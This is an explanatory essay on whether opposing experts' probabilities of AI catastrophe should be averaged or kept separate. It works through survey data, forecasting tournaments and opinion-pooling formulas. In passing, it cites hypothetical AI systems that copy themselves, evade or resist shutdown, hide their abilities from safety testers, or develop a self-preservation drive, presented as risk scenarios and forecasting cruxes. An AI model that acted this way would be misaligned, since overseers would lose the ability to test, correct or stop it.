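# Should AI catastrophic risk estimates from opposing expert camps be averaged or kept apart?

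## What does it mean to average expert risk estimates or to keep them apart?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and forecasters have given very different estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity this century. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero. ("P(doom)" is the field's shorthand for such a probability.) A government or funder that wants to act on expert opinion can merge the estimates into one probability, which statisticians call opinion pooling, or keep them apart and look for a policy that does acceptably whichever view turns out to be right.

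*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, documents one case unusually well. In spring 2023, the researchers had eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics debate for eight weeks. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. At the end, the median member of the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

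Suppose a minister asks for the average. The arithmetic mean of the two figures is 10.06%, or about 10.1%. But many statisticians would average the odds instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4 and 0.12% to odds of about 1 to 832. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

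- odds: 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and 0.0012/0.9988 ≈ 0.0012
- geometric mean of the odds: √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173
- back to a probability: 0.0173/1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

The arithmetic mean of the two camps' figures is 10.06%, about six times the 1.7% given by the geometric mean of their odds. Both are reasonable averages, but they treat very small numbers differently. If the sceptics' figure had been a hundred times smaller, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only to 10.00%, while the geometric mean of the odds would have fallen tenfold, to 0.17%. Averaging the individual forecasts doesn't remove the gap. The 22 final forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues print have an arithmetic mean of 11.9%, a median of 2.2%, and a geometric mean of odds corresponding to 1.2%.

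### What the percentages mean

An insurer who puts the chance of a car accident at 5% a year means that about one driver in twenty has one each year. The 20% for an AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person expects the event. It can't be a frequency, because there is no population of comparable centuries in which to count catastrophes. Someone who holds this belief must also give 80% to the event not happening, and should regard a bet at odds of 1 to 4 as fair.

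Such figures became general news in September 2026, when the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, covered the questions about p(doom) that followed. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the percentage has no data behind it and makes a guess look scientific. Shendruk is right about the data, if data means frequencies, but that is no reason to keep guesses vague, since numbers at least expose disagreement. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, offers probabilities explicitly as current best guesses, because two people can agree that there is a "significant risk" while expecting quite different things.

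Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can't be tested the way most forecasts can. We can check whether about a fifth of the events to which forecasters give a 20% chance come true, but that takes many events, and this catastrophe will happen once or not at all. Even if humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, that will be only weak evidence about which camp was right. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two camps equally likely to be right. The concerned camp gave that outcome an 80% chance and the sceptics gave it 99.88%, so by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) the observer's confidence in the sceptics should rise from 50% to about 56%. A catastrophe would be far more informative, but there might be no survivors to learn from it. The same asymmetry may distort the forecasts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes a warning that forecasters on the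 prediction website Metaculus probably lean towards optimism, since "points won't matter if everybody dies."

The forecasts can also be less precise than their decimal places make them look. One sceptic in the 2023 study raised a forecast tenfold twice, ending at one in a million, and made the second change "with frankly very little in the way of logic." A change of that size by one person has no visible effect on the arithmetic mean of the 22 forecasts, but it moves the geometric mean of their odds by about a tenth.

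Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability is the wrong thing to ask for. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable probability of rolling a star is 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen. But the evidence establishes only that at least one of the six faces has a star, which gives 1/6, and all three unseen faces could also have stars, which would give 4/6. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance rather than randomness. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk and that a single percentage hides it.

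Lohn takes the medians from the start of the 2023 study, 25% for the concerned and 0.1% for the sceptics, and shows that both groups could hold exactly the same evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics would then differ only in having much more evidence against it, while the concerned would be almost wholly ignorant. This is possible because Lohn's conversion divides the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against, leaving out ignorance. It is only an arithmetic possibility, and Lohn concedes that the reasons participants gave point to a real difference in how strong they found the case for catastrophe. But nobody asked them the further questions that would have separated the two explanations, and an average of their probabilities cannot show which is right.

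### Which catastrophe, and by when

Two estimates need to be about the same event before anyone pools them, and often they are not. Extinction means that no humans remain. Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe a little more widely, as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. An AI takeover that left people alive in reasonable numbers might not count under either definition. One concerned participant cut a forecast of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% after coming to put 10% on a takeover of that kind. The cut mostly reflected what counted as an existential catastrophe, not how dangerous that person thought AI was. Carlsmith, by contrast, counts the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe, and puts the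 chance of one from power-seeking AI at more than 10% by 2070.

The same 22 people also answered questions about other outcomes, and the gap between the camps depends heavily on which outcome one picks:

| Event | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
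| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| The same group of outcomes, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

So the sceptics do not regard AI as safe. Their median forecast is a 30% chance of at least one of these severe outcomes, including extinction, over the next thousand years, with most of that chance after 2100. The choice of average makes a large difference in the top row but hardly any in the bottom row, where the two methods give 35% and just under 35%.

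Other surveys use still lower thresholds, a common one being the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In a tournament that the same institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe of that size by 2100 and a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The groups therefore differ by a factor of about six on catastrophe and eight on extinction. Comparing the experts' 12% with the superforecasters' 0.38% would give a factor of 32, but those figures are for different events, and their average would not estimate the probability of either.

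The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a panel survey from May and June 2026. Its questions included harms that a country could easily survive. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. For the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. These last two figures are conditional probabilities, so pooling them with an unconditional figure requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is.

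The date in a forecast can change as easily as the threshold when someone restates it. The Anthropic researcher wrote "within the next decade", which from September 2026 runs to 2036, but Shendruk's article gives the date as 2030. The word "cause" also needs a careful definition. In the 2023 study, a catastrophe counted as AI-caused if a panel judged that it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. One sceptic remarked that, with AI in everything, almost any disaster short of an asteroid strike would then qualify.

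### One number, or one model for each camp

If the estimates concern the same event, a pooling function can combine them. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define a pooling function as any rule that takes several people's probabilities and returns one collective set. In their example, three climate experts put the chance of a given rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the equally weighted arithmetic average is 0.5. Other pooling functions give more competent experts more weight or take a geometric average.

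A pooled number is appealing because it fits straight into an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons this way about AI safety research in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he writes that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That calculation takes the reduction as given. If a programme instead removes some fraction of whatever risk exists, its benefit depends on the starting probability. If, for simplicity, the catastrophe is the death of all eight billion people now alive, a programme that removes a tenth of the risk saves about 80 million expected lives with the arithmetic mean of 10.1%, and about 14 million with the 1.7% from the odds. With the concerned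 camp's own estimate, it saves 160 million, and with the sceptics', a little under one million.

Keeping the camps apart means keeping each camp's model as well as its percentage. The model is an account of what would cause a catastrophe and what would prevent it, and the camp's probability follows from it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast, and traces their disputes about AI risk mainly to different causal models and forecasts, and much less to different moral values. This matters for policy because the models have implications for what would work, and the percentages don't. The tenth of the risk in the example above was an assumption, and a sceptic and a pessimist might well disagree about that fraction too. Nor can a planner learn from the 10.1% figure whether safety tests would catch a dangerous system in time.

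If the models are kept separate, a planner can assess each policy twice, first assuming the concerned camp is right and then assuming the sceptics are. A long halt to AI development looks good on the concerned camp's model, but on the sceptics' model its main effect is to lose years of medical and economic gains. Unrestricted development looks bad on the first model and good on the second. A third policy might let development continue but require companies to stop once tests find a system that can copy itself and evade shutdown. If that policy is nearly as good as the best option on both models, there is a case for choosing it without first deciding who is right. That condition may well not hold, though, because someone who thinks a dangerous system would hide its abilities from testers will rate the policy as little better than no restriction. Planners can make this kind of comparison systematically,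 over many possible futures, using robust decision making, a method from the research organisation RAND.

RAND developed its tools for deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (RAND, 2025) uses the term for situations where the people with a stake in a decision do not know, or do not agree, what each action would lead to and with what probability. The two groups in the 2023 study clearly meet this description. Read literally, it also covers three climate experts who say 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and few people would object to averaging those. The label therefore doesn't settle whether pooling is a mistake. That depends on how far apart the experts' models are and on what the planner wants the answer for.

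### Reporting, believing and deciding

A set of expert estimates can serve at least three purposes: reporting what experts think, forming one's own belief, and choosing a policy. These purposes call for treating the estimates differently.

An average is a poor way to summarise divided opinion in a report. Only two of the 22 participants in the 2023 study ended within five percentage points of the overall arithmetic mean of 10.1%. A pooled figure also partly reflects recruitment, since the organisers chose to have eleven people on each side. With two sceptics for every concerned participant and the same group means, the overall mean would have been about 8%. It is less misleading to report each group's median, with a note on who gave the estimates and for which event.

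Someone who wants to form their own belief, and thinks it should be a single probability, has to go beyond the two medians and ask who is likely to be right and whether the experts rely on the same evidence. Lohn distinguishes between a new expert who brings independent evidence and experts who disagree about evidence they share. Suppose two experts give 15% and 20%. If they have read the same articles, a merged figure of about 17% seems sensible. If each started from even odds and then found separate evidence against a catastrophe, the two findings reinforce each other, and the merged figure drops to 4.2%, lower than either expert's estimate. People do revise their beliefs in response to other people's, though not always by formula. One sceptic in the study, citing the wisdom of the crowds, doubled a forecast to 0.02% because most participants were above it. An equal-weight average of the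 group would have been 11.9%.

A policy, however, may not need an agreed belief. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which every member adopts as their own opinion, from a compromise, which members use only when they act for the group. A committee can act on a compromise, and sometimes it doesn't need even that. Another sceptic in the study thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same response, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Gowers, too, agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical AI safety while unsure how worried to be.

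The trouble comes with expensive policies, where the threshold for action may fall between the estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines the maximum probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth from AI. If that maximum were 5%, a planner who took the arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% would stop development, while one who took the geometric mean of the odds would let it go ahead.

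## Do AI experts fall into opposing camps, and why do they disagree?

The 20% and 0.12% estimates come from a study whose organisers sought out people who disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues found their concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, and through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has increasingly focused on AI. Recruiting this way guaranteed a gap, so the gap can't show that AI experts in general divide into two camps.

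AI experts seem to divide more clearly over how AI will develop than over how likely a catastrophe is. Their risk estimates form one wide, lopsided spread, and experts who share a picture of AI development can still give different numbers. A camp here means a group of experts who share such a picture and whose estimates lie close together and far from another group's. Whether camps exist matters because, if nearly all experts gave estimates close to one of two figures, an average would describe a view that almost nobody holds. If estimates instead run continuously from zero to 99%, any line between camps is arbitrary, and a planner who draws one has to ignore or reassign the experts near it.

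### What surveys found in 2026

The best recent data on catastrophe come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe monthly surveys of 339 experts, including people from industry and academia. The survey of May and June 2026 was the panel's ninth wave. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median expert gave these probabilities:

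| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore about how fast AI will progress. Suppose, for simplicity, that two experts consider only these scenarios and both accept the 2% and 10% figures for 2100. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 90%, their overall estimates are 2.8% and 9.2%. But views on speed can't produce more than a fivefold gap in this example, because every estimate has to fall between 2% and 10%. The two groups' estimates in the 2023 study differed by a factor of 167, though for a rarer event.

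The panel's written reasons suggest that the camps also disagree about how governments behave under pressure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would go on to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A forecaster could hold either view, however much they knew about AI.

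A median doesn't show whether a panel is divided. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts makes up about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. This doesn't settle whether the experts fall into camps, because two tight clusters and one smooth spread can have the same variance.

People who work on AI safety give higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential-risk work asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. That median is five times LEAP's, but the question covered every cause, not just AI, and included disempowerment, which could happen without anyone dying. Also, few people attend such a summit unless they already think the risk is high.

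What I find more telling about these 59 answers is how little they agree.

The safety leaders' estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. In odds, 50% is about six times 14%, while the medians of the two 2023 groups differ about 208-fold. On that scale the safety leaders form a loose cluster, though no single number could represent them all.

Other surveys are easy to misread as evidence for one camp or the other. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which 272 international experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each carry at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. This doesn't show that they all belong to the concerned camp, because a loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic, and the risks included inequality and unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The study also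 used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and see the group's results in between. This tends to bring answers together, which is useful for reaching a group judgement but makes it hard to tell whether the experts were split into two camps at the start.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, seems to point the other way. Its team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential threats were mostly not their main worry. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still name disinformation first, because it is happening now. The team valued the answers as a record of how researchers see the risks, not as predictions.

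Policy preferences are just as hard to turn into probabilities. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). A respondent could take that position whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 25% or 1%, as the sceptic who found both "too damn high" would point out.

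### One wide spread or two clusters

If experts formed two tight clusters around 0.1% and 20%, few of them would answer anything in between. But the middle is well populated. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. Roughly 40% of respondents gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

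Some critics suspected that unworried researchers had abandoned the survey partway through, which would push the median up. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds with a worst case in which the least concerned 5% of people left before the end and the least concerned 5% of those remaining skipped an extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median. So at least one respondent in twenty answered exactly 5%. The calculation covers only people who started the survey, not those who ignored the invitation, and many respondents may have chosen 5% without much thought because it is a round number. Still, the respondents who answered 5% don't belong to either of the 2023 groups.

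In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI-caused extinction and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the participants. The eightfold difference between the medians is small compared with the spread of individual forecasts, which ranged from about one in a million to 37% even after excluding the seven people who answered zero and then the highest and lowest 5% of the remaining forecasts.

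Because the estimates span such a wide range, whether experts appear to form camps depends partly on the scale of the chart. If a hundred experts' estimates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 37%, as many would fall between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%, and there would be no clusters. But about 72 of them would be below 1%, so an ordinary percentage chart would seem to show a block of sceptics at zero and a thin tail of worried experts.

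Public statements make the division look sharper than the surveys do. Scribner lists estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, alongside Yampolskiy's 99.99%. LeCun gives no figure and calls the outcome "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." In September 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke that month of a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon, but gave no number. These people were not all talking about the same event.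 A researcher who thinks the probability is 2% is also unlikely to make a headline, so a list of quoted figures will tend to leave out middling estimates even if many researchers hold them.

### Two pictures of advanced AI

Experts divide more clearly over what they expect advanced AI to be like. Field asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

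But these beliefs can cluster without the experts forming two separate groups, just as height and weight are correlated without there being two kinds of person. The average rating for the statement that AIs will be mere tools was 3.06, almost exactly neutral, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.07. The standard deviation would have been 2 if half the sample had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and 1.4 if the answers had been spread evenly over the five options, so a good many respondents must have given moderate answers. Only the AI safety researchers stood well apart, averaging 1.29 on the claim that we can always turn AIs off, against 2.93 for academics. They made up only 9% of respondents, about ten people, and most of them had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The tool and agent views are better understood as two ends of a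 range, with many experts somewhere between them.

In the 2023 study, sceptics and concerned participants both expected powerful AI but disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would continue to require humans.

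Rosenberg and colleagues traced the gap to four questions:

- how long AI will take to get far beyond humans in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human will remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Modest differences at each step would be enough to produce very different overall estimates. Suppose, as a simplification, that catastrophe requires four things to go wrong in sequence. Someone who gives each a 67% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 20% overall. Someone who gives each a little under 19% arrives at 0.12%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 3.6 at each step and 167 overall.

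The concerned participants might well reject the way this sum is set up, because it treats survival as the default. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the concerned group's account of its own position began with the point that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right", and that the sceptics left this out when they summarised the other side. If survival requires four things to go right, each with a 67% chance, then the chance of survival is 20% and the chance of catastrophe is 80%, instead of the other way round.

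The default a person finds natural depends on their priors, the expectations they hold before looking at the details. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Readers of the summary disagreed about who has the burden of proof. One thought the concerned side had to rely on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting something without precedent. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a reason to rely on them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records should count heavily against a position. That is a fair point, but the superforecasters earned those records on short-range questions, and their skill may not carry over to forecasts about 2100.

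There is some evidence that the difference in priors extends beyond AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert in the XPT put the chance of catastrophe from all causes by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Those totals include AI, which weakens the evidence, but they are consistent with superforecasters expecting less upheaval of any kind.

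### The search for a crux

The main aim of the 2023 study, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, was to find cruxes, meaning questions that will be answered soon, usually by 2030, and whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the study and the concerned participants 31. The researchers judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither group moved much towards the other. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public, rather than anything a sceptic had told them.

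One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theory but said they would respond to demonstrations, so a positive finding would worry them. A negative finding would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. The researchers calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5.

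That looks like a dismal result, and it is tempting to conclude that evidence will never bring the two sides together. But much of it is arithmetic. If people are consistent, their forecast today equals the average of the forecasts they would hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. The researchers illustrate a useful crux with a concerned person at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, each of whom gives their crux a 20% chance of happening. Suppose that both have the same question in mind:

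- If the crux happens, the concerned person moves to 6.2% and the sceptic to 3.37%, a gap of 2.8 points.
- If it doesn't, they move to 29.7% and 0.41%, a gap of 29.3 points.
- The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 ≈ 24 points, which is exactly the gap they have now.

So a question can have an expected narrowing of zero even if one of its answers would nearly end the dispute. For any question, as long as the more worried person stays more worried whatever the answer, the gap is expected to narrow only if the two people disagree about how likely each answer is. The small figure for the METR question therefore doesn't rule out a large convergence after a particular result.

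A more serious obstacle is that the two groups were mostly waiting for different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is probably because trusted colleagues would change their minds only in response to surprising news. But it also means that eleven estimates from one side are not eleven fully independent judgements.

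### Which disagreements an average can handle

Averaging makes most sense when experts differ because each knows something the others don't. Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. In the survey, 63% of experts had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would share sub-goals such as staying switched on. Experts who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The causation might also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also had participants read one of four short texts and found no clear effect on their views. Ignorance also can't explain why sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject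 didn't change their minds. Unshared knowledge is a good reason to average estimates, but it probably explains only a small part of this disagreement.

Guesswork is another good reason to average. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", and if the errors in those guesses are independent, averaging will cancel some of them out, though it won't remove errors that everyone shares. The XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and this may have drawn participants towards that figure. It can hardly explain why superforecasters' and experts' estimates differed by a factor of eight, unless one group was much better at ignoring it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics made a related complaint about how AI Impacts had framed its questions. If a question's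 wording pushes every answer upwards, the remedy is to ask it in several different ways, because collecting more answers to the same wording won't help.

When experts define AI risk differently, their estimates need to be restated under a common definition before anyone decides whether to average them or keep them apart. In LEAP's rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some forecasters thought AI would be so widely involved that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others counted the main non-AI dangers separately. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same number of deaths from the same wars and epidemics but give different figures for AI. Restating the estimates doesn't always bring them closer. One critic of the 2023 study's definition thought it captured only about a quarter of the existential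 catastrophes to expect from AI, because AI could take over without the economy or the population collapsing. Under a broader definition, the concerned group's estimates might rise much more than the sceptics'.

Disagreements over priors are harder to resolve, because no experiment will establish whether the arrival of advanced AI is more like that of past technologies or more like that of humans among the mammoths. A planner who can't choose between these comparisons may reasonably give some weight to each, which produces a weighted average. That average is defensible as a statement of the planner's own uncertainty, as long as nobody mistakes it for an expert finding.

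The reason not to pool experts' estimates is that people who disagree about how AI works will disagree about what to do. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool will want rules for the people who use it, while someone who expects an uncontrollable agent will want proof that a system is safe before anyone builds it. These differences correspond only loosely to experts' risk estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues found that members of the same group disagreed about which dangers were most likely, and two experts can both put the risk at 5% when one fears terrorists with AI-designed weapons and the other fears a system that resists shutdown. Sorting experts by their estimates would put these two in the same camp, even though a policy that reassures one might not reassure the other.

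## What does each way of averaging probabilities assume?

Statisticians mostly combine experts' probabilities using one of three rules: linear, geometric or multiplicative pooling. With equal weights, these rules turn the 20% and 0.12% from the 2023 study into 10.1%, 1.7% and 0.03%. To choose between rules, theorists write down axioms, which are requirements for a good rule, and work out which rules meet them. One axiom is that if all the experts give the same probability, the pooled probability should match it. Even this axiom is right only in some circumstances, and a lot depends on why the experts' probabilities differ.

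### Three formulas

The formulas refer to possible worlds, meaning complete answers to all the questions the experts have considered. If the only question is whether an AI catastrophe happens, there are two worlds. If the experts also consider what might cause it, there are more, and the event "catastrophe" covers several of them. Dietrich and List define the rules as follows:

- Linear pool: P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A), for every event A
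- Geometric pool: P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ, for every world ω
- Multiplicative pool: P(ω) = c × P₀(ω) × P₁(ω) × … × Pₙ(ω), for every world ω

P₁ to Pₙ are the experts' probabilities. The weights w₁ to wₙ are non-negative and add up to 1, and c is the constant that makes the pooled probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1. P₀ corrects for what the experts believed before they gathered any evidence of their own. In the simplest version, P₀ is the same for every world, so it has no effect.

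For a yes-or-no event, the geometric pool is the geometric mean of the odds, and the simple multiplicative pool is their product. Multiplying the two camps' odds, 0.25 and 0.0012, gives 0.0003, or a probability of about 0.03%, which is lower than either camp's estimate. This result would be correct in some cases, even though it looks absurd.

The linear and geometric pools often give similar answers for probabilities in the middle of the scale. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, imagine a meteorologist whose three weather models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of a direct hurricane hit on Miami. The linear pool is 35% and the geometric pool is 31%, a much smaller gap than the one between the two pools for AI catastrophe.

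### The case for the linear pool

A theorem that Aczél and Wagner published in 1980 and McConway in 1981 makes linear pooling look like the natural default. It uses two axioms:

- Eventwise independence: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.
- Unanimity preservation: if the experts agree on every probability, the pool agrees with them.

If there are more than two possible worlds, the linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity. If two events can't both happen, the pooled probability that either happens must equal the sum of their pooled probabilities. Roughly speaking, the pooling formula D must therefore satisfy D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y), and the only formulas that do so without producing negative probabilities are weighted sums. Unanimity then requires the weights to add up to 1.

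The theorem doesn't hold when there are only two worlds, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Their pooled probabilities must add up to 1, but the geometric mean of the odds meets this requirement too. So the theorem is no reason to prefer 10.1% to 1.7% as the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

Geometric averaging can give a different total risk when a panel distinguishes kinds of catastrophe. Suppose two experts both put the risk at 5%, but one mainly fears terrorists with AI-designed weapons and the other a system that resists shutdown. Each gives 4.5% to the catastrophe they fear more and 0.5% to the other. The geometric mean is 1.5% for each kind and 95% for no catastrophe. These add up to 98%, and rescaling them to 100% gives a pooled risk of 3.1%, although both experts said 5%. If the organiser had asked only about catastrophe in general, the pooled risk would have been 5%.

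Elkin and Pettigrew show the same effect in *Opinion Pooling* with forecasts of heavy rain, light rain and no rain. Where experts disagree about the details, an organiser can lower the pooled risk by listing more kinds of catastrophe, or raise it by listing more kinds of safe future. The linear pool can't be changed this way, which Dietrich and List count as one of two practical arguments for eventwise independence. The other is convenience, since a committee can deal with one question at a time.

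A weighted average of probabilities must keep each expert's weight the same on every question, or the results may not add up to 100%. This rules out trusting alignment researchers more about AI takeover and biologists more about engineered pandemics, which would seem sensible. Suppose an alignment researcher gives 10% to takeover, 2% to a pandemic and 88% to neither, while a biologist gives 2%, 6% and 92%. If a committee takes the takeover figure from the alignment researcher, the pandemic figure from the biologist and the average for "neither", it gets 10%, 6% and 90%, which add up to 106%.

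Eventwise independence can also waste information. Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, describe someone who asks two political scientists whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether he is an extraterrestrial. One professor gives New Jersey 90% but is also certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. That certainty is a good reason to disregard the 90%, but a linear pool with fixed weights can't take it into account.

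Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be defended as a fair way to give each member a say on each question, but that nothing in the axioms makes it a good way to combine what the members know. Elkin and Pettigrew are more favourable, reporting a theorem that if a pooled opinion is not a weighted linear average of the members' opinions, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. This counts against 0.03%, because both camps would expect 0.12% to be closer to the truth. It doesn't help choose between 10.1% and 1.7%, though, because 1.7% is also a linear average, with weights of 8% for the concerned camp and 92% for the sceptics.

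### What happens when new evidence arrives

External Bayesianity is the requirement that pooling and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling. Suppose an evaluator publishes a test result that both camps consider five times likelier if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, everyone should multiply their odds by five. With equal weights, the linear pool gives two different answers:

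- Update first: the concerned camp goes from 20% to 55.6% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.6%. The average is 28%.
- Average first: the average is 10.06%, or odds of 0.112. Five times that is 0.559, which is a probability of 36%.

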